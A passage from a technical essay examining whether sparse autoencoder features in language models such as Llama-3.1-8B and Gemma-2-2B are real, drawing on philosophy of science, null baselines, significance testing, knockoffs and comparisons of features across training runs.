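By this standard both the circle and the days are real, as descriptions of different things. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so listing the average activation for each of the seven days takes 28,672 numbers. If the averages lay exactly on a circle, they could be described by a centre and two axes, which take 12,288 numbers, plus a radius and seven angles. The real averages will miss the circle somewhat, and the misses count as exceptions, but the circle can still make the description much shorter. For a single mention of a weekday, naming the day takes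 at most 2.8 bits, and a precise angle adds little because the activations cluster around the days. Dividing the circle into 24 pieces is worse, because naming a piece can take 4.6 bits and many of the pieces would cover nearly empty space.

### Whose prediction counts

Dennett's view makes prediction relevant again, because a pattern that shortens the description of data also helps someone guess the next item. But his test is much easier to pass than a comparison with probes. He imagines two people betting on the same data, Jones with a simple pattern and Brown with a complicated one that makes fewer errors. Both get rich, and Dennett counts both patterns as real. A feature that loses to a linear probe is like Jones's pattern, and it fails Dennett's test only if it does no better than chance.

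Dennett has in mind predictions made by an outside observer, such as a researcher who uses an SAE feature to guess what text the network is reading or what it will do next. The network also predicts the next word, but it may not use the same patterns as the researcher. For example, a researcher can use the month circle to tell which month an activation represents, but Llama-3.1-8B adds months without using the circle.

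A similar dispute has arisen over grammar. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) uses Dennett's idea of real patterns to argue that what linguistic theory describes can be real even if no built-in circuit in a brain or neural network matches it. Two of its critics, Nefdt and Ladyman, ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head. The corresponding distinction for an SAE feature is between the input claim and the claims about the network.

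Dennett also says in a footnote that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found a causal power. That seems too hasty for neural networks. In prompts with clock times, early hours moved the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, so an observer could have used the shift to guess the time better than chance. But steering along the ring had almost no effect on the predicted hour.

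He also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. This could apply to two SAEs that divide the same activations differently, a problem discussed in a later section. The view is less convincing for the computation claim, because researchers can intervene on a network in ways they can't intervene on a person's beliefs.

### Natural kinds

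Philosophers call a group of things a natural kind if the grouping reflects how the world is organised, and not just what people find convenient. Gold is the usual example, while "things on my desk" is not a natural kind. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) takes a similar view of features, defining them as the fundamental, indivisible units of a network's representations and comparing them to cells in an organism.

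This is stricter than Dennett's view, since it implies that some ways of dividing the activations are wrong. It also makes the weekday case harder to settle. Engels and colleagues' definition would make the seven days reducible, like breeds of dog, if each had its own dimension. If the days instead share a plane, they are much harder to split by any rotation, and the circle starts to look like the basic unit. The days mean the same in both cases, so what counts as a unit depends on the geometry.

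Another account of natural kinds fits better. It defines a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together, as with biological species. Each day of the week in Llama-3.1-8B seems to fit this definition. Its activations cluster, and small departures from the cluster have little effect on later layers, so slightly different activations function as the same day. On this account, the seven days are kinds and the circle is a relation among them. An SAE with one feature per day would therefore divide the activations correctly, whereas one that split the circle into 24 arcs would not. However, Gupta and colleagues warn that nobody fully understands what causes these regions of low sensitivity.

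### Names and the tests behind them

Psychologists face a similar problem with quantities such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that predictive power alone does not make something a test of anxiety. The test also needs a nomological network, a set of relations that a theory predicts among anxiety, other attributes and things people can observe. Researchers check the relations one by one, and the test has construct validity to the extent that they hold. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes this as a middle way between insisting that the quantity exists as a cause and caring only about whether the score is useful.

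The circle's name can go through the same process. Suppose somebody says that it represents time passing through the week.

| If the circle represents time, then | Result |
|---|---|
| The days should be in calendar order | Holds in several models |
| Changing the position should change the day the model reasons from | Holds in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (Engels and colleagues) |
| Points between two days should represent the hours between them | Fails in Llama-3.1-8B (Gupta and colleagues) |
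| Adding days should mean moving around the circle | Fails in Llama-3.1-8B (Feucht and colleagues) |

The evidence supports naming the circle "day of the week" but not "time". I find this more useful than a verdict on whether the circle is real, because it shows which conclusions can safely be drawn from the circle.

The same approach exposes labels that are too broad. A better name for the "living room" feature that missed the French phrase would have been "the English words 'living room'". *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) describes the general problem of an instrument that classifies texts correctly from surface cues without testing for what defines the concept.

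Interpretability may not be a single quantity. If several scores all measure it, they should roughly agree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared common scores for SAEs on vision models with an automated interpretation score. They found that the common scores did not correlate with the automated score or with one another.

The weakness of construct validity is that the web of laws that defines a concept has no natural end. Cronbach and Meehl thought we would know what anxiety is once we knew all the laws involving it, and *ALIGNS* (2025) notes that these laws are still undiscovered 70 years later. Nobody will do that much work for each of a million features, so researchers have to choose which relations to test.

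### Useful without being real

An instrumentalist would say that none of this matters as long as the features are useful. Dennett's example is the centre of gravity, which has no matter of its own but makes calculations much easier. He quotes one philosopher who treats it as a useful simplification that is strictly false, and another who treats it as perfectly real. An instrumentalist would accept an SAE that cuts the circle into 24 pieces if the pieces help someone find a fault in a dataset.

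This is a sensible attitude to features used only to suggest hypotheses. The usual reply is the no-miracles argument, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adapts to neural networks. According to this argument, a theory's success would be a miracle if the things it describes did not exist. The argument applies only where there is impressive success, and SAE features have had little of that against good baselines. False theories can also succeed, as Ptolemaic astronomy did.

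Instrumentalism works less well when someone wants to use a feature in a new setting. Someone who treated the weekday ring as a dial would get smooth changes when steering near the output of Llama-3.1-8B and sudden jumps when steering in an early layer. They couldn't have predicted the jumps from past success with the dial, but they might have if they had known how the network uses the ring.

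## Whether a feature beats chance

All four claims about a feature start from a match between the feature and something else, such as a label, an effect on the network or a fact about the world. A large dictionary has so many features that some will match by luck. Suppose half of 100 texts contain a concept, and a dictionary has 73,728 features whose values are pure noise. A typical feature would separate the texts with an AUC near 0.5, but the best of the 73,728 would reach about 0.75. With 1,000 texts, the best would still reach about 0.58.

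Testing the chosen feature on fresh texts removes this kind of luck, because a noise feature falls back to 0.5. It doesn't remove matches that come from the structure of ordinary text or from the evaluation method, since these recur on fresh texts. To detect them, researchers need a null comparison, which means running the same evaluation on something built to contain no learned structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a well-known warning in neuroscience, a study in which researchers scanned the brain of a dead salmon and found apparent activity because they had tested thousands of spots without correcting for it. The paper turns the null comparison into a significance test:

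$$p = \frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

$B$ is the number of null models, and $b$ is how many of them score at least as well as the real one. Getting $p$ down to 0.05 takes at least 19 null models, and with exactly 19, all of them have to score worse than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one high-end chip to train each dictionary on real activations, so training 19 null dictionaries at that rate would take more than nine days.

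Whether a feature beats chance also depends on what the researcher randomises. Randomising the labels tests whether the feature is related to the concept at all. Randomising the SAE tests whether training it added anything, and randomising the network tests whether training the network did.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

On artificial data there is a direct test, because researchers know which features an SAE should find. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. A direction counted as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine above 0.8 with it. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

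The first version of the paper concentrated on two SAE designs, both of which failed. The current version covers four, and one of them does far better:

| How often the true features occur | Three of the designs | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Some much more often than others | 7–9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| All equally often | Almost none recovered (two of the designs) | 99.9% recovered |

The three designs in the upper row reconstructed well but recovered few features, though still more than chance would. The best of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with a given target, so a random dictionary would recover nothing at a threshold of 0.8. The designs recovered the most frequent features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

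The TopK result rules out the broadest reading of the first version, that SAEs can't find the true features even in a simple case. Korznikov and colleagues regard the result as an artefact of the simplified data, since TopK had no similar advantage in their tests on real activations. But TopK also did best on the more realistic artificial data of *SynthSAEBench*, where features are correlated. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the other three.

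### Three partly frozen dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. They trained three of these on the same activations:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, trains as usual.
- The frozen encoder keeps the templates random. Only the thresholds and the directions can change.
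- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction turn, but its cosine with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In the label test, half of the 100 passages activated the feature, so guessing would score 0.5. The probing test used only the best feature for each concept. The editing test, called RAVEL, tries to change one fact about a subject without changing others. In Korznikov and colleagues' example, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

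The main result is that the frozen versions match ordinary SAEs on labels (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single frozen version achieved all three scores. The label and editing scores come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which had the highest probing score of the three frozen versions on this layer. The frozen decoder's random directions also carried some information, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them to vary in the same way as real activations. With directions drawn evenly from all possible directions, the probing score was 0.67.

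"Match" also overstates how close some of these comparisons are. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, with three training runs per version, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at reconstructing activations in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21, and at editing in 20. With only three runs, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the versions were equally good.

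### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen version can't have learned the model's features. In 2,304 dimensions, the chance that a given target has a cosine of 0.8 or more with any of the 73,728 random starting directions is below $10^{-315}$. A soft-frozen direction therefore almost certainly can't reach a given target, though it can get much closer than this figure suggests.

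Take a random start $r$ and a target $f$ at right angles to it, both of length 1. The direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length 1, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Its cosine with the start is 0.8, which the rule allows, and its cosine with the target is 0.6. Every direction in the dictionary has this much room. If the start already has a cosine $c$ with the target, the highest cosine it can reach is

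$$0.8\,c + 0.6\sqrt{1 - c^2}$$

The best of 73,728 random starts typically has $c$ of about 0.09, which gives 0.67. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a feature with a cosine of 0.67 to the target would be a blurred version of it, not a random direction, and the rule leaves room for a lot of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. The second column of the table below applies the same calculation to each limit. The scores are from their tests of one SAE design, BatchTopK, with all directions initialized uniformly at random.

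| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest cosine reachable with a target | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 (soft-frozen) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit (ordinary SAE) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions turn by up to 18° (a cosine of 0.95) raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and editing from 0.56 to 0.68. Such large gains from a small turn mean that the soft-frozen version isn't a good baseline for chance. They don't prove that the directions turned towards the model's own features. The encoder may instead learn to pick useful combinations of nearly random directions, as Korznikov and colleagues suspect. One could check by measuring whether soft-frozen directions end up closer to the features of an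 ordinary SAE than random starting directions are.

The editing score should be compared with the score of an edit that does nothing. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing gets 0 on the first measure and 1 on the second, so it scores 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.56 is only 0.06 above that baseline, while the ordinary SAE's 0.72 is 0.22 above it. At layer 19, ordinary SAEs scored 0.51 and the frozen versions 0.49 to 0.51, so their scores are similar there mainly because none of them edits well.

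Label and probing scores depend on when a feature is active. The encoder can still learn this in both decoder versions, so freezing the directions is only partly relevant to these scores. The frozen encoder is the more relevant null, and its labels were much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

The criticism holds up best for probing. The restricted versions' scores barely change as their directions get more freedom, and even the completely frozen version scores only 0.05 below the ordinary SAE. A feature's probing score alone is therefore little evidence that the SAE learned that feature's direction. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs.

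### Features of untrained networks

Another null baseline trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomised network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before any training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same overall magnitude. In a further control, they gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which removed even the word's identity.

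Heap and colleagues put 100 features from each SAE through automated interpretation. In many settings, features from random networks had label scores similar to those from trained networks, especially in the larger models, though they scored noticeably worse in the smallest. Only the control with fresh random vectors scored close to chance.

A random network can yield interpretable features because text itself has structure. Particular words are rare, and even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activity, which an SAE can pick out. The label "the word 'serendipitous'" could then be accurate, making the input claim true, but the feature would not be evidence of anything the network had learned.

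Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature, they calculated how its activity was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token $t$, in the passages that activate it most. A feature that is active on one token has $H = 0$, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has $H = 3$. $H$ rose from layer to layer in trained models, as one would expect if later features depended more on meaning and less on particular words. It stayed low in random models. But a high $H$ does not prove that a feature is abstract, because $H$ was also high throughout in the control with fresh random vectors.

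The result limits what an average label score can show. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained networks than from random ones, and they mention earlier work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks. Individual features can differ just as much between trained and random networks. A random network might well have a feature for the word "bridge", but it is hard to see how it could have one active on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs.

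Image models allow a more demanding test. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched features to attributes that people had labelled in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's breast. Untrained SAEs matched more attributes as their dictionaries grew, as expected by chance, so the researchers subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. They also edited photographs to change a single attribute, such as making a plain breast spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. Untrained SAEs scored near zero on this test. On the bird photographs, two of the three existing measures they tried hardly distinguished trained from untrained SAEs, and the third gave the untrained SAE the higher score.

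For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded much worse to the edits. Comparing only the matches would have favoured the wrong dictionary, even after subtracting an untrained dictionary's score.

### Scores that are too noisy to compare

A null comparison needs a reliable score. If a score varies a lot from run to run, a trained dictionary and a random one can look alike when they aren't. Chanin's audit of SAEBench tested the reliability of its scores by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE, tracking the scores while SAEs trained, and comparing them with the ground truth on artificial data.

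From the repeated runs, Chanin calculated how large a difference between two single scores has to be before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. These are some of the results for an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
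| Removing a false cue, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Damage to one class, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues used the probing test with five datasets, on the same layer of the same model. Their headline gap, 0.72 against 0.69, is smaller than the 0.035 needed to tell two single runs apart. They averaged three runs, which helps, but a score this noisy is still weak evidence on whether frozen dictionaries match ordinary ones. Repeating the comparison on the 113 datasets would be much more informative.

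The last two rows are scores that Chanin recommends dropping. For Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), researchers train a probe on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. They then remove the features most related to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. For Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), they remove the features that matter most for one class, such as a profession, and check whether the probe for that class loses more accuracy than the probes for other classes. When researchers removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data, when many features were removed at once, the SCR score was negatively correlated with how well the SAE had recovered the true features.

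Chanin also trained four similar variants of one design, three times each. Of 34 versions of the scores, only seven separated the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Researchers who compare similar SAEs using one training run of each may therefore choose one that scored higher by chance.

### Features that are silent when they should be active

A feature can beat any of these nulls and still be active on only some of the inputs that fit its label. Label scores barely reflect this. Suppose 1% of ordinary passages are harmful requests, and a feature is active on a fifth of those and on nothing else. A typical test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. All 50 active passages fit the label "harmful requests", and on average fewer than one of the others does. The label would score over 99%, although the feature misses four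 out of five harmful requests.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it is active on texts similar to those that activate it. They estimated it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate the feature.
2. Show them to a language model, without any label, and have it write ten similar passages.
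3. Run the new passages through the network and the SAE.
4. Count the share on which the feature is active.

Leaving out the label matters because a vague label could lead the language model to write passages that shouldn't activate the feature. To check that the new passages were similar, Tian and colleagues asked people to judge them without knowing where they came from. The judges found 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

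Most features did well, but some with good labels did not. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features tested had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. These figures probably understate the problem, since Tian and colleagues had to leave out almost 80% of the features they sampled because they were too rare or weren't reliably active on shortened versions of their own passages.

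One known reason a feature fails to activate on relevant text is absorption, in which a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because the dictionary also has a feature for algebra. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven designs they tested.

In TopK SAEs, a feature's sensitivity may depend more on the number of features allowed to be active than on dictionary size. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately on GPT-2 in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* and tested whether features stayed active when a text was paraphrased. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 reduced the sensitivity of rare features from 0.65 to 0.50, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Their largest dictionary had only about 12,000 features, so this doesn't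 contradict the decline that Tian and colleagues saw between 65,000 and a million.

The cause seems to be the cut-off in TopK. Rare features often only just make it into the top $k$, and a small change in wording can push them out. Features closest to the cut-off dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone would have made the rare features less reliable. Some of the lost features may represent particular words, and those should stop activating when a paraphrase replaces the word.

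### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

The null comparisons above mostly test a whole dictionary, but researchers often want to know which of several hundred features are related to a particular label, and how many of those on their list are there by luck. Movva and colleagues divided 0.05 by the number of tests, a correction meant to avoid even one false finding. With hundreds of tests, it can also reject many true ones. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list.

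*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses knockoffs, a method from statistics, to test whether a feature beats chance. A knockoff is an artificial feature that resembles the original but has no connection of its own with the label.

1. **Make the copies.** The researcher generates a knockoff for every feature without looking at the labels. The copies have to be so similar that swapping any feature with its knockoff would leave the statistical pattern of the whole set unchanged.
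2. **Let them compete.** A single regression predicts the label from all the features and all the knockoffs.
3. **Compare each pair.** For feature $j$, the statistic is $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient and $\tilde\beta_j$ is its knockoff's. A feature that adds nothing is interchangeable with its copy, so its $W$ is as likely to be negative as positive.
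4. **Set the threshold.** Features with a strongly negative $W$ lost to their own copies, which only luck can explain. Luck should produce about as many strongly positive values, so the number below $-t$ is an estimate of the false findings above $t$. The researcher picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and keeps the features with $W_j \ge t$. Here $q$ is the false discovery rate that the researcher will accept.

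Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features, out of 32,768, in an SAE for the smallest Pythia model. The data were sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. With $q = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. At most 11 features can have had a $W$ of −0.158 or lower, because $(1 + 11)/129$ is 0.093 and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 0.1.

If the method's assumptions hold, about 13 or fewer of the 129 should be false on average over many such studies. Enkhbayar slightly overstates this by saying that at most 10% of this particular list is false. The assumptions are also doubtful here. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas many SAE features are zero most of the time. Such a feature would often be easy to tell from its knockoff, and the guarantee depends on the two being interchangeable.

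Enkhbayar's conclusion that 75% of the features tested carry no information about sentiment goes too far, because the method tests whether a feature adds information beyond what all the others provide. Two features that both track praise could each fail because the other makes it redundant, like the two measurements in Breiman's hepatitis data. A feature that fails might also have a real effect that was too small to detect with 4,096 sentences.

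### What survives a null comparison

Knockoffs control for chance associations between a feature and a label, but they don't show what will happen if somebody changes the feature. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that data on such associations generally can't show this. Two networks could behave identically on every natural text and still respond differently when someone pushes an activation in a direction that no natural text does. This limit applies to correlations, probes and significance tests, however carefully a researcher corrects them. In their experiments on four models, linear probes correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the probability of the answer only 17–35% of the time. Predictions from the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes) were correct 91–97% of the time.

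*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much a good null comparison can establish. It linked each feature to the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, and accepted the link if the token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 null features, including random directions and scrambled versions of real features, failed this test. The researchers then removed real features that had passed and checked whether the model got worse at predicting the linked token in particular. It did for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were equally active but linked to other tokens.

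The association was therefore informative, since a specific effect was about 90 times as likely when it was present. But in more than half the cases, the test did not support the claim that the feature helps to predict the token. Some of those features may have had effects that the test missed. When the researchers also activated features that were normally silent, at least one of the two tests supported 70% of the features.

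### Checking results as they arrive

Experiments that change a network's activations can also produce false findings by chance, because researchers can look at the results during the experiment and decide when to stop. Suppose someone runs a standard test at the 5% level after each batch of data and stops as soon as the result is significant. If there is no effect, the chance of a false finding is about 14% with five looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is eventually certain.

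*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts methods that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. The main tool is the confidence sequence, a series of confidence intervals updated with each new result. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, so the researcher can safely stop collecting data at any point.

One way to build such a test is to bet against the null hypothesis. In each trial, a researcher removes the chosen feature and, separately, a random feature with similar activity, and records which removal damages the model's answer more. If the chosen feature is nothing special, its removal should do more damage in half the trials. The researcher starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and always bets 40% of it on the chosen feature, so the money is multiplied by 1.4 after a win and by 0.6 after a loss. If the null hypothesis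 is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can stop and reject it at the 5% level as soon as the total reaches 20. Fifteen wins and four losses would be enough, since $1.4^{15} \times 0.6^4$ is about 20.2.

In Asiaee's experiments, betting methods needed 10 to 30 times less testing than a simpler kind of confidence sequence. The framework also lets researchers concentrate on inputs where they expect an explanation to fail, then reweights the results to correct for that choice. The experiments covered a network that recognizes handwritten digits and a known circuit in GPT-2, not SAE features, but the mathematics doesn't depend on what the researcher changes. In some of the experiments, the data did not support an apparent difference between two methods.

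Protection against repeated looks doesn't protect against testing many features. Someone who tests 1,000 features and wants at most a 5% chance of even one false finding has to require 20,000 units for each feature instead of 20. When the effect is real, reaching the higher threshold takes relatively few extra comparisons, because the money grows exponentially. For a feature that wins 80% of the time, it takes about 18 comparisons to reach 20 units and about 60 to reach 20,000.

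## Whether different methods and runs find the same features

A feature can pass all of these tests and still be missing from the next dictionary trained on the same network. If a different random initialization or a larger dictionary gives a different list of features, at most one list can be the complete set the network uses.

### Why sparsity can prefer the wrong features

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each as a vector of length 1 at right angles to the other five. Every input has one colour and one shape, so the activation for a blue square is the "blue" vector plus the "square" vector.

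A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds this activation with two active features of value 1. The L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, has a "blue square" feature that points halfway between the two directions:

$$d = \frac{\text{blue} + \text{square}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This feature alone reconstructs the activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is only $1.41\lambda$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, so the loss is lower for the one with nine features, even if colour and shape are independent. A TopK SAE has no penalty but can fail in the same way. If it allows one active feature per input, it can reconstruct every input with the nine combinations but not with the six separate features.

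The example depends on colour and shape always being equally strong. If the square appears at half strength, the "blue square" direction no longer fits exactly, and its closest reconstruction has a squared error of 0.125. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total loss is about 0.23 for the combined feature and 0.15 for the correct, separate features. A large enough dictionary could still avoid this error by having several "blue square" features, each for a different ratio of strengths.

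### When the data allow only one dictionary

In 2015 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer worked out conditions under which sparse data have only one solution. Suppose every activation is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a list of $m$. The list is then identifiable, apart from the order and scale of the directions, if these conditions hold:

- No two different codes with at most $k$ active features give the same activation. This is true when no direction in any set of $2k$ can be built from the others in the set.
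- The data cover the possible combinations of $k$ features, with enough examples of each at varying strengths.
- The learned dictionary has $m$ features and rebuilds every activation exactly with at most $k$ of them.

The colours and shapes violate the second condition, because no input is both blue and red and because the strengths never vary. The nine-feature dictionary also violates the third, because it is the wrong size.

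These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. TopK recovered nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial features when they were equally common, even though no dataset could include all of the about $5 \times 10^{51}$ possible combinations of 20 features from 3,200.

Real networks probably violate all three conditions to some extent. Nobody knows how many underlying features a language model has, and SAEs never reconstruct its activations exactly. Some concepts also occur only when another does. For example, every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a".

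Even if there is a single best dictionary, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that the SAE loss has many local optima, solutions that no small change can improve. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on part of the data will eventually find the same features as one trained on all of it, if training gets close to the best solution and that solution is unique. When two runs disagree, either condition may have failed.

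### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often replace a broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This seems harmless, because the larger dictionary appears to give a more detailed view of the same thing.

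Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion", at right angles to each other. The word "lion" should activate both, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. But if the "lion" feature's direction tilts to include "starts with L", that feature alone can reconstruct the activation with a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, as "blue square" did. The general feature then stays inactive on "lion" but still activates on other words that start with L. This causes no reconstruction error that training could correct, because "lion" always starts with L.

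In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained TopK SAEs of different sizes on text embeddings. They measured how often each feature was active on inputs starting with particular letters, and they give figures for the letter A.

| Dictionary size | Feature | Active on "ah" | Active on "ab" | Active on "ap" | Active on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | General "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
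| 2,048 | General "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0.3% | 89% | 0% |

In the larger dictionary, the general feature does not activate on most inputs that start with "ab", and the "ab" feature activates instead. The direction of the "ab" feature also contains a substantial part of the general "a" direction, as expected from absorption. Labelling the general feature "starts with A" after looking at a few examples would therefore be wrong for most words that start with "ab".

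The general feature's accuracy fell as dictionary size increased, then recovered in still larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed as many active features in the smaller dictionaries as in the largest. Much of what people call splitting may therefore come from allowing too few active features.

### Two runs that differ only in their random start

Paulo and Belrose measured how much an SAE's random initialization affects the features it learns. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on one layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

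The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine. Pairing off the most similar features first can give a worse result. Suppose the cosines between two features in one dictionary and two in another are:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
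| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Taking the best pair first matches A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.50. The algorithm instead matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for an average of 0.825.

Paulo and Belrose matched features twice, once using the encoder's templates and once using the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

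They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the features in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature independently had a 42% chance of reappearing in each of the other runs, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some features therefore seem to appear in nearly every run, while many others rarely reappear.

Features that reappeared in more runs had higher label scores on average, but some that did not reappear also had good labels. One of these, with a label score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have discovered the first feature.

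Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared fewer features when they used larger dictionaries or allowed more active features, and more when they trained for longer. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which may explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% of features in common. Shared starting weights can also make dictionaries look more alike than independent training would. Google DeepMind started all its Gemma SAEs from the same random seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another team match features between layers.

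### What larger dictionaries add

If a network has one true list of features, a different random start should not change which features are found, but dictionary size still could, because a small dictionary cannot hold the whole list. Leask and colleagues therefore asked what larger dictionaries add. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no feature in the set breaks down into smaller ones.

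Stitching copies a single feature from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rises if the smaller SAE already covers it, because the reconstruction then includes the same information twice. Both happened with the SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, so the larger SAEs contained some features that the smaller ones had missed and some finer versions of features the smaller ones already had.

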